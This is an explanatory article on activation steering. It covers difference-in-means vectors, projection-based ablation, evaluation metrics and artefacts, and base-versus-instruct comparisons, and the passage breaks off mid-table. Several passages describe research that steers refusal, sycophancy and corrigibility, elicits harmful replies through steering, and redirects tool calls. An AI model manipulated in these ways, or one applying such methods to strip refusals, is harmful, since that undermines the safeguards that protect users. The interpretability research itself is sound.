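# Does instruction tuning make language models easier to steer through their activations?

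## What is activation steering, and how does a base model differ from an instruction-tuned one?

Activation steering is a way to change what a language model writes without altering the prompt or the model's weights (the parameters that training sets). While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Adding a vector for cheerfulness should make the replies more cheerful, and subtracting it should make them gloomier.

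Most language models in everyday use began as base models, which are trained only to continue text. Further training, called instruction tuning, turned them into instruct models, which answer requests. Researchers have steered both kinds by adding a vector to their activations, but their results disagree on whether instruction tuning makes steering easier.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

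A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table to get a starting list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the list. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then processes each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites what is there; each adds its output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as follows, where xᵢ is the list for the token at position i when the layer begins:

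x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The running total is called the residual stream, and steering papers usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the idea. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 1,600-dimensional space. The additive design suits steering well because a vector added at layer 13 stays in the sum, and later layers take it as input along with everything else.

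Steering is based on the hypothesis, which Arditi and colleagues describe as widely held, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If honesty corresponds to a direction, moving an activation along that direction should change how honest the output is. Steering tests this causally, because the experimenter changes the activation and observes the resulting text.

### Making a steering vector and applying it

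The commonest recipe is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on examples that show a trait and on examples that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The subtraction is more informative when the two prompts in a pair differ in little besides the behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions with an answer letter attached at the end. The prompts in a pair differ only in that letter, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) pairs a plain request with the same request plus a constraint, such as a requirement that the answer be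 valid JSON (a strict data format). Researchers also read the activation at different places. Panickssery and colleagues read it at the answer letter, Stolfo and colleagues at the last token of the input, and Arditi and colleagues at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction.

Applying the vector takes one line. At the chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation h by

h ← h + αv

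where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α pushes away from it. Papers differ on which tokens get the addition. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the prompt, Arditi and colleagues at every token including the prompt, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, at the last token only. The layer usually comes out of a sweep in which the experimenter tries them all. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat the best layer was the 13th or one close to it, and Tan and colleagues settled on layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

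Values of the steering strength α are not directly comparable across models. A steering vector has a length as well as a direction, and the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so α = 1 may have a small effect in one model and a large effect in another. Some researchers therefore rescale their vectors to a common length first. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the quality of free text, so they restricted the range. Typical artefacts, or unwanted side effects of steering, are repetition, incoherence and leaving the task.

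Instead of adding a direction one can remove it. Let v̂ be the vector v divided by its own length. The product v̂ · h measures how far h extends along v̂, and subtracting that much of v̂ leaves nothing in that direction:

h ← h − (v̂ · h) v̂

Arditi and colleagues call removing a direction by projection "directional ablation." They add a vector at a single layer but remove a direction at every layer and every token, which stops later layers from adding it back.

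### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and that the trait is cheerfulness. Two cheerful replies give the activations (5, 0, 4) and (3, 2, 6), with the average (4, 1, 5). Two neutral replies give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), with the average (1, 1, 1). The steering vector is the difference:

v = (4, 1, 5) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 0, 4)

The second number differs between individual replies but not between the averages, so the second entry of v is 0. The length of v is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

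Now the model is writing a new reply and its activation is h = (2, 3, 1). The component along v̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, compared with 1.4 for the neutral average and 6.4 for the cheerful average. The possible interventions give these results.

| Intervention | New activation | Component along v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3, 1) | 2 |
| Addition, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3, 3) | 4.5 |
| Addition, α = 1 | (5, 3, 5) | 7 |
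| Addition, α = −1 | (−1, 3, −3) | −3 |
| Removal by projection | (0.8, 3, −0.6) | 0 |
| Setting the component to the cheerful average | (4.64, 3, 4.52) | 6.4 |

With α = 1, the state moves slightly past the cheerful average. If the reply had already been cheerful, with a component of 5.6, say, the same addition would have raised it to 10.6, far outside the range of the examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection to plain addition: the formula ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine the result. Projection sets the component to 0, but neutral replies in the example sit at 1.4, so a component of 0 does not correspond to the absence of the trait. The rule in the last row of the table avoids both problems by choosing the strength separately for each activation, and Stolfo and colleagues use it for format instructions.

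A difference in means also yields only one direction, which may not fully capture a trait. In each of 13 instruct models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different types of refusal have geometrically distinct directions, though these share a large component.

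### From base model to instruct model

Every model in this literature is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which tends to continue a prompt the way its training text would. Lambert's textbook on the later training stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

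Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first step in turning a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on example conversations, and the loss is computed only on the answer tokens. It learns to follow the question-and-answer format and to imitate the example answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgments of whole answers. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original version.

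Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. This method contributed much to the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 onwards, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

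Developers combine the stages differently. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe, as about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1 puts large-scale reinforcement learning near the start and returns to SFT afterwards. The older models that Arditi and colleagues studied also differed. Qwen Chat and Yi Chat got their safety behaviour from fine-tuning, while the Gemma and Llama models got theirs from preference optimisation. The term "instruct model" therefore covers models trained in different ways. When a matched pair (a base model and the instruct model trained from it) differs under steering, the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the difference.

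### The chat template and prefilling

Tuning also changes the input format from plain text to a conversation wrapped in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Many templates also have a slot for a system prompt, which holds instructions for the whole conversation.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used software library, explains that language models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they have had chat training. The chat text used to train an instruct model differs from ordinary text only in the tokens the template adds, so those tokens matter a great deal. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance, and two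 instruct models trained from the same base can require different ones, as Hugging Face shows with a pair of models based on Mistral-7B.

Because the model only continues text, a developer can also write the start of its answer, which is called prefilling. To get JSON, for example, the developer opens the assistant's turn with a curly bracket and the name of the first field, and the model continues from there. Prefilling is also useful in steering experiments because it gives a base model and an instruct model the same opening words to continue.

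### How steering moved from base models to chat models

Early work on activation addition used base models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) ran GPT-2-XL on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference between their activations as the steering vector. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. These experiments tested topic and sentiment, so the model did not need to recognize questions or answer them. Later versions of the paper added OPT and LLaMA-3.

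Panickssery and colleagues objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs. They applied it mainly to Llama 2 Chat, in part to see how steering interacts with RLHF. Instead of weddings, they steered sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct or modify it). On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the same model's sycophancy score, which went from 0.63 to 0.60.

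Much of the later work kept to chat models. Tan and colleagues say they steer instruction-tuned models because earlier work did, and all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models are chat models. Stolfo and colleagues steer four instruct models and use base models only to test how vectors from the instruct versions work on them. Direct comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version are therefore scarcer than the size of the steering literature suggests, and methods developed on chat models may not suit base models as well.

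### Two claims to keep apart

When an instruct model steers better than its base, one possible explanation is that tuning has changed the activation space, so that the same kind of vector now has a larger or cleaner effect. Tuning does change activations. Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviours from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and compared them by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The similarity fell with depth, apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15. Yet vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15, so a good deal of the structure survives tuning. Showing that the changes make a model easier to steer would take separate evidence.

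The other possible conclusion is that base models are harder to test fairly. Arditi and colleagues' method reads activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and a plain-text prompt to a base model has no such tokens. Scoring is also harder. Lambert notes that evaluators often compare the probabilities of the possible answers, because base models lack the question-and-answer format needed to check generated text, and that scores can drop sharply when a test's format doesn't match the way a model writes. If a base model responds to a question about honesty with five more questions about honesty, it will fail an answer-matching test regardless of how the vector changed its activations.

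## How is steering success measured, and what counts as a messy result?

A steering experiment needs to measure at least how much the target behaviour changed and how the rest of the text was affected. Researchers can measure each in several ways, and their choice can determine whether a base model or its instruct version appears easier to steer.

### The logit difference and its slope

The simplest tests use questions with two possible answers. A model's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits. Tan and colleagues take the difference between the logits of the two answers:

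m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

Panickssery and colleagues instead reported the trait answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, which equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The two measures rank answers in the same order, but the same change in m changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A rise in m from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.98 to just under 1. Two models with the same change in m can therefore show very different changes in probability if they started at different values of m.

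To summarise the effect of steering strength, Tan and colleagues measure the average m at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fit a straight line. They call its slope steerability. If m rises from 1 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. Neither α nor the slope is directly comparable across models.

An average can also hide inputs that move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that almost half the inputs in several of their 40 datasets had a negative slope, and they call such inputs anti-steerable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared m with and without the vector on 36 datasets. Steering lowered m on about a third of all inputs, and the share in each dataset ranged from 3% to 50%. Answer labels account for part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the labels when they made the vectors, but the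 models were still easier to steer towards "A" in some datasets and towards "B" in others.

The model doesn't write an answer in these tests, so the logit difference doesn't show how good its text would be under steering.

### Trait scores from a judge

For free text, researchers usually have another language model score how strongly each output shows the trait. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, score outputs from 1 to 4 at five steering strengths and fit a line for each prompt, so their measure is again the slope of the score against α. Others report the change in score at one chosen strength.

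Judges agree with people only moderately. In *AxBench*, a steering benchmark that many later studies follow, the correlation was 0.58 between the judge and human raters and 0.57 among the raters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.55 for the presence of the trait but only 0.19 for fluency. The raters gave 77% of outputs the top mark for fluency, which left little variation for a judge to match. A small gap between two models' judged fluency is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

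A trait score also depends on the steering strength, α. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) chooses the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those that keep average coherence at 75 or above out of 100. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) finds the strength that brings each method to the same coherence and compares trait scores there. Matching coherence is fairer than matching α, but it assumes that every model can reach the target. A base model that rambles without steering may not reach it at any strength.

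### KL divergence and the usable range of α

KL divergence measures how much steering changes the model's predictions, whatever the change is about. If p is the unsteered probability of each possible next token and q the steered one, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) averages this over contexts. No judge is necessary, and a base model can take the test as easily as an instruct model. The drawback is that KL has no direction. Suppose a model is evenly split between "good" and "bad" as the next word. Steering it to 90% "good" gives a KL of 0.51, and so does steering it to 90% "bad".

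Ong and colleagues instead look for the widest range of α around zero in which every sampled output passes two checks. The first is that the steered text's perplexity under the unsteered model rises by at most 20%. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so it is high when a model assigns the text low probability. The second check requires a minimum share of unique content. This catches loops that perplexity can miss, since a word repeated for the twentieth time is easy to predict.

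The ranges ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's narrowest range was therefore five times as wide as Gemma's widest. To account for this, Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width of its range, which gives the total change possible before the text degrades, and they still compare effects only within a model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) selects the layer and the two endpoints of the range together, on the grounds that a layer's usefulness is limited by the range over which it can be steered.

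### Kinds of artefact

Some of the clearest examples of messy output come from an art project. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continue a Joseph Conrad novella indefinitely, using its own output as input, while they steered the prose between calm and storm. One passage degenerated into the word "sailors" repeated over and over. Repetition loops like this are the easiest artefact to detect automatically. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards any output in which a token occurs more than 15 times in a row, along with outputs shorter than five tokens and those with a perplexity above e⁵, or about 148.

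Incoherence is harder to define by rule, so a judge usually assesses it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that it can set in suddenly. When the experimenters steered Qwen3.5-27B at α = 1, all 313 replies passed a coherence threshold, but only 63 passed at α = 3 and only 4 at α = 5. The experimenters were looking for replies that were both harmful and coherent, and they found few at either end of the scale because weak steering changed little and strong steering left almost no coherent text.

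Output can be fluent and still stray from the task. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the story sometimes drifted from Conrad's steamer to characters called Kael and Lyra under twin moons. At other times the model dropped the story and gave a crisis line number, as a chat assistant would. The crisis-line responses appeared almost exclusively under steering. Because this behaviour comes from chat training, counting it as an artefact puts instruct models at a disadvantage, while counting unanswered questions does the same to base models.

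Steering can also break the output format, for example by dropping a bracket from JSON or a heading from a template. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question and found that a combined score for fluency and format fell once α became large.

Finally, a steered model may fail to end its reply. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), under one of the three steering methods compared, replies steered towards compassion grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at α = 4 and above. Steering towards honesty left the length stable. Many tests cannot detect this problem because they cut the output off early. *AxBench*, for instance, allows 128 tokens, so a reply that would have ended at 300 looks the same as one that would never have ended.

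### Why the unsteered rate matters

Wei and colleagues' judge marked 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering with a fixed vector for each target. It also marked 50% of the passages that the same model wrote without steering, and 44% when a prompt described the desired weather instead. Steering therefore added 15 percentage points, and the rest came from having a small model write for hundreds of steps from its own output. Degenerate text also made further degenerate text more likely in this setup. Without intervention, 82% of continuations were clean after ten clean passages, compared with 28% after ten degenerate ones.

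The same correction can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a base model produces artefacts in 40% of outputs without steering and 50% with it, while its instruct version goes from 5% to 20%. The base model has the much higher steered rate, but steering added 10 points there and 15 in the instruct model. The difference in points can also mislead, because a model that starts at 40% has fewer clean outputs left to spoil. Steering spoiled nearly the same share of previously clean outputs in both models, about 17% in the base model and 16% in the instruct model.

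### The harmonic-mean score

Many studies combine the trait with text quality in a single number. The convention comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who tested steering on 500 concepts. A judge gives each output 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/trait + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

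By design, low scores dominate the harmonic mean, and if any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A vector that made the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly would therefore get no credit for the concept, though it would get some under a plain average. Wu and colleagues use this score to choose the steering strength on half of the instructions, then evaluate that strength on the other half.

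The harmonic mean's penalty for a low mark is misleading when the mark is low for reasons unrelated to steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026), a study of vectors for explaining by analogy, uses the harmonic mean with marks from 1 to 5, and its Gemma-2 base models scored about 1.2 for instruction-following under all conditions. If steering raised the trait mark from 2 to 3 in both such a base model and an instruct model that scores 4 for instruction-following, while fluency stayed at 3, the harmonic mean would rise by about 0.2 for the base model and 0.5 for the instruct model.

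| Model | Trait | Fluency | Instruction-following | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unsteered | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.80 |
| Base, steered | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| Instruct, unsteered | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.77 |
| Instruct, steered | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.27 |

The trait moved equally far in both models, but the steered base model scores 2.0 and the steered instruct model about 3.3. Subtracting the unsteered scores doesn't remove this gap, because the base model gains 0.2 and the instruct model 0.5. Since the base model's instruction-following score stays at 1.2, it would reach only 2.4 out of 5 even with perfect scores for trait and fluency.

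Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. It is reasonable to prefer the model with the higher score for getting a usable answer in a certain style, but anyone testing whether a direction controls the trait should compare the trait mark alone with and without steering.

### What evaluation suites find about damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses SteerScope, the broadest recent test of damage from steering, to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Besides the target trait, SteerScope tracks eleven possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, and changes in bias and refusal. It measures each against the same model without steering, so that the unsteered rate isn't mistaken for an effect of steering.

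Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. One of the strongest methods, which is trained and adjusts its strength from token to token, raised the concept score of Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2. It also worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range.

Difference-in-means vectors performed worse. The results below are for English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three columns use the 0–2 scale. The random vectors come from the same procedure with the examples shuffled.

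| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, random vector | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B, random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

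In the smaller model, difference in means lowered relevance and fluency each by almost as much as it raised the concept score. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept gain was still 0.31, but the losses more than doubled, to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency. Anyone measuring only the concept score would have concluded that the vector worked just as well in these languages.

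Steering can also affect behaviours it wasn't aimed at. Ong and colleagues tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on their four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most of the variation was along one axis, from terse to elaborate answers.

*AxBench* and SteerScope test only the instruct versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The experiments by Tan, Braun and Subbiah and their colleagues also use only instruct models, so none of these studies provides base-model figures for damage to compare with its own. Five of SteerScope's eleven side-effect measures, including the tests of knowledge and truthfulness, could be run on a base model because they compare the logits of the possible answers and do not require a written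 reply.

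## When matched pairs are steered the same way, which model responds better?

In most direct comparisons, the instruct model scores higher after steering. Its lead ranges from almost nothing to most of the scale, and a few tests end in a tie or favour the base model. Instruct models already do better on many of these tests without steering, so part of the lead is often there from the start.

### Explaining by analogy in seven pairs

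Xu steered seven matched pairs towards explaining by analogy. An analogy might compare two computers opening a connection to someone knocking on a door before speaking, whereas a literal account would list the messages the computers exchange.

The 1,000 topics came from questions on Reddit, such as how bar codes work. For each topic, Xu wrote prompts that ask for a technical explanation and prompts that ask for an analogy. Xu used 600 topics to compute a difference-in-means vector for each model at the last token of the prompt. Xu then gave the model a prompt asking for a technical explanation and added the vector at every token. A large Qwen model graded the responses for analogy, fluency and instruction-following, and the scores are the harmonic means of these grades, out of 5. Xu used another 100 topics to choose the best layer for each model and the remaining 300 for the final test of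 the instruct models.

The vector works in instruct models. Adding it raised Gemma-2-9B's score on the final test from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22. Subtracting the vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogy mark from 3.22 to 2.41. Asking the model for an analogy worked better than adding the vector, with a score of 4.54.

The steered scores below are from the development set. The last column gives the instruct model's score on the final test without steering.

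| Pair | Base, steered | Instruct, steered | Instruct's lead | Instruct, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 2.14 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 2.54 | 3.22 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 1.99 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.77 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.66 | 3.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.09 | 2.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 2.98 |

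The instruct model leads in every pair, by about two points or more in Gemma and by less than one in Llama and Qwen. Xu concludes that every base model contains the analogy direction, but that the direction affects the output only to the extent that the model has seen instructions during training. On this account, the Gemma base models don't respond to steering, while the Qwen base models already respond to some extent.

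### The missing unsteered scores

Xu gives no unsteered scores for the base models, so the table doesn't show how much steering changed their scores. This matters most for Qwen-2.5-14B, whose base version scored 3.05 with steering and whose instruct version scored 2.98 without it. A base model that just answered the question literally could therefore reach about 3. If the Qwen base model scores 3.0 without steering, then steering had almost no effect, but if it scores 2.2, steering raised its score about as much as the instruct model's, which rose by 0.8 on the final test.

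A score near 3 also doesn't require much of an analogy. Fifteen human raters gave literal explanations from three instruct models an average analogy score of 1.32. The Qwen judge gave literal explanations from the same models about 2.7, although on a larger set of topics. The judge ranks the conditions in the same order as the raters, but its scores start far above the bottom of the scale.

The near-tie in the Qwen-2.5-14B pair is doubtful for another reason. The instruct model scored 3.14 on the development set and 3.78 on the final test, with the same layer. In the other six pairs, the two scores differ by at most 0.17, and sampling error is too small to explain a difference of 0.64. If the table used 3.78 instead of 3.14, the instruct model's lead would be 0.73, almost the same as Llama's.

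The Gemma base models, at the other end of the table, score low on instruction-following, which keeps their harmonic mean low however the vector affects their analogies. The gradient in the table could therefore mostly reflect how well base models answer questions. Xu acknowledges that the Gemma results cannot separate this ability from steerability, and relies on the Qwen base models, which can follow instructions, to show that steerability depends on pretraining. But without the Qwen models' unsteered scores, their results cannot show this either.

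### "Base" covers different amounts of instruction data

Xu's reading does point to a real problem with matched pairs. Developers use the name "base model" for models with quite different training. According to Xu, Gemma 2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining. Qwen 2.5's developers mixed instruction data into a pretraining set of 18 trillion tokens and used SFT-quality text near the end. Comparing base and instruct models therefore measures the effect of nearly all the instruction data for Gemma, but only the later part for Qwen. A small difference between the Qwen models would not show that instruction data has little effect.

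It is harder to establish whether the amount of instruction data explains the gradient. Xu did not measure that amount and compared only three model families, which also differ in architecture and in the rest of their training data. Xu's list of models describes the pretraining of both Llama 3.1 and Gemma as pure next-token prediction, yet Llama's base model scored 2.35 and the Gemma base models scored between 1.36 and 1.88. The three Qwen models also share a description, but their leads range from 0.09 to 0.66.

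### KL, cosine similarity and the workable range of α

Xu offers three further measures in support of the gradient, of which KL divergence is the most useful. Steering at the best layer changed the Gemma-2-9B instruct model's predictions by a KL of 0.094, while KL in the base model was at most 0.018 at any layer. This suggests that the vector has less effect in the base model, regardless of how well that model answers questions. However, a shorter vector in the base model would also produce a lower KL, and Xu did not scale the vectors to the same length.

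Xu interprets these figures inconsistently. In the results section, Xu reports low KL in the Gemma base models and concludes that the vector fails to reach the output, but in the discussion section, Xu says that KL in these models is high and that steering turns the output into noise. Xu also interprets low KL in two opposite ways, which KL alone cannot distinguish. In the Gemma base models, Xu takes it to mean that no path leads from the direction to the output. In the Qwen-2.5-32B instruct model, where KL is only 0.004, Xu takes it to mean that the path already exists and steering merely reinforces it.

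Cosine similarity between the base and instruct vectors does not follow the gradient. The highest similarity Xu found across all combinations of layers was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen pairs, 0.37 to 0.66 for the Gemma pairs and 0.30 for Llama. Llama is below both other families, although the gradient would put it between them. The high Qwen values also depend on being able to choose any combination of layers. When both vectors come from the layer that is best for the instruct model, the similarity is 0.17 to 0.46 for Qwen, 0.31 to 0.55 for Gemma and 0.23 for Llama.

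The third measure is the range of α that works. Gemma's instruct models did best at α = 1 and collapsed at 1.5 and above. Llama did best at 1.5, and the Qwen models were still improving at 2, the highest value tested. Xu infers that tuning leaves Gemma's analogy direction in a narrow corridor, while Qwen's has more room around it. But α = 2 may be a smaller push in Qwen than in Gemma, relative to the size of each model's activations. The test also covered only instruct models, so it doesn't show whether tuning widened or narrowed these ranges.

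Part of the collapse at high α came from repetition of the word "imagine". Each token has an output direction, and moving an activation along it raises that token's score. In Gemma, the analogy vector's component along the output direction of "Imagine" was about 10% as long as the whole vector. At α = 2, this raw vector made Gemma write "imagine" 37 to 40 times in an answer, and the harmonic mean fell from 3.0 to 1.4. Llama wrote it 4 times, and its harmonic mean fell from 2.8 to 2.6.

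Xu projected the directions of "Imagine" and similar words out of the vector, which shortened it by only 1% to 5%. The count fell to between 3 and 6 in Gemma and to 1 in Llama. At α = 3 and above, the cleaned vector could still make a model get stuck repeating "Okay" or "picture". All the scores in the table come from cleaned vectors.

### Switching tool calls

A test with a definite right answer doesn't require a judge. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models to call a different software tool from the one needed for the user's request. (The first author is not the Wu of *AxBench*.) The prompt lists tools, such as a weather service, a calculator and a translator, followed by a request. It ends with the start of the answer in JSON, stopping where the tool's name belongs, so the model's next words are the name.

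For each tool, the experimenters average the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. To switch a model from tool a to tool b, they subtract the average for a from the average for b and add the difference once, at the last layer and the last prompt token, before the model writes anything.

Fifteen tools give 210 ordered pairs of a source and a target. When steered at α = 0.7, eight instruct models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. In the three models also tested with random vectors of the same length, those vectors switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

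The top figure is close to the maximum possible. An edit at the last layer directly changes only the first token the model writes. Four of the tool names begin with "get", and once a model has written "get", it completes the name of the tool it would have called anyway. So at most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) can switch, and the three best models switched 161 to 163.

### The gap by model size

Wu and colleagues also steered base models the same way, but with a plain prompt instead of the chat template. The table gives the percentage of successful switches, first for the base model and then for the instruct model. A switch counts as successful in the 15-tool column if the first token is right, and in the 5-tool columns only if the full name is right.

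| Pair | 15 tools, α = 0.7 | 5 tools, α = 0.7 | 5 tools, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 27 / 27 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 27 / 54 | 20 / 33 | 22 / 65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48 / 83 | 58 / 83 | 77 / 100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55 / 100 | 67 / 90 | 90 / 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84 / 100 | 80 / 98 | 97 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 / 81 | 57 / 92 | 75 / 97 |

The smallest Gemma models both score the same as a model that always writes the same name, so their results tell us nothing about steering. From 1B upwards, the instruct model leads throughout. Its lead narrows at 27B, to 16 points with 15 tools and to 3 points with 5 tools at α = 1. The instruct models had little or no room left to improve there, so the lead narrows because the larger base models improved. With full names on the 15-tool list, the base model scored 27% and the instruct model 56% at 4B, while at 27B they scored 62%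 and 78%.

The instruct models still switched tools more often than the base models when Wu and colleagues counted only pairs where the unsteered model had named the right tool. The rates were 58% against 26% at 4B, 78% against 62% at 27B, and 60% against 46% in Llama. Without this restriction, base models might do worse only because they are worse at choosing tools. The unsteered 4B base model named the right tool in 67% of pairs, compared with 93% for the instruct model. Unlike the analogy scores, the restricted rates show a difference in the response to steering, although the prompt formats also differed.

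Results were less consistent with tool lists from real customer-service software, and the instruct model did not always respond better. With an airline's tools, the 27B base model switched 97% of pairs and the instruct model 77%. With a retailer's tools, the 12B base model switched 93% and the instruct model 80%. The Llama models tied on both lists. These results are weaker evidence than the 15-tool results because most of the figures come from only 30 pairs and the vectors were made partly from the test requests.

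### The gap by steering strength

The comparison also depends on α. Wu and colleagues tested six strengths on 20 pairs from the 5-tool list, with these percentages of successful switches:

| Model | α = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B base | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Gemma-3-1B instruct | 5 | 30 | 45 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B base | 5 | 30 | 55 | 80 | 75 | 65 |
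| Gemma-3-4B instruct | 0 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

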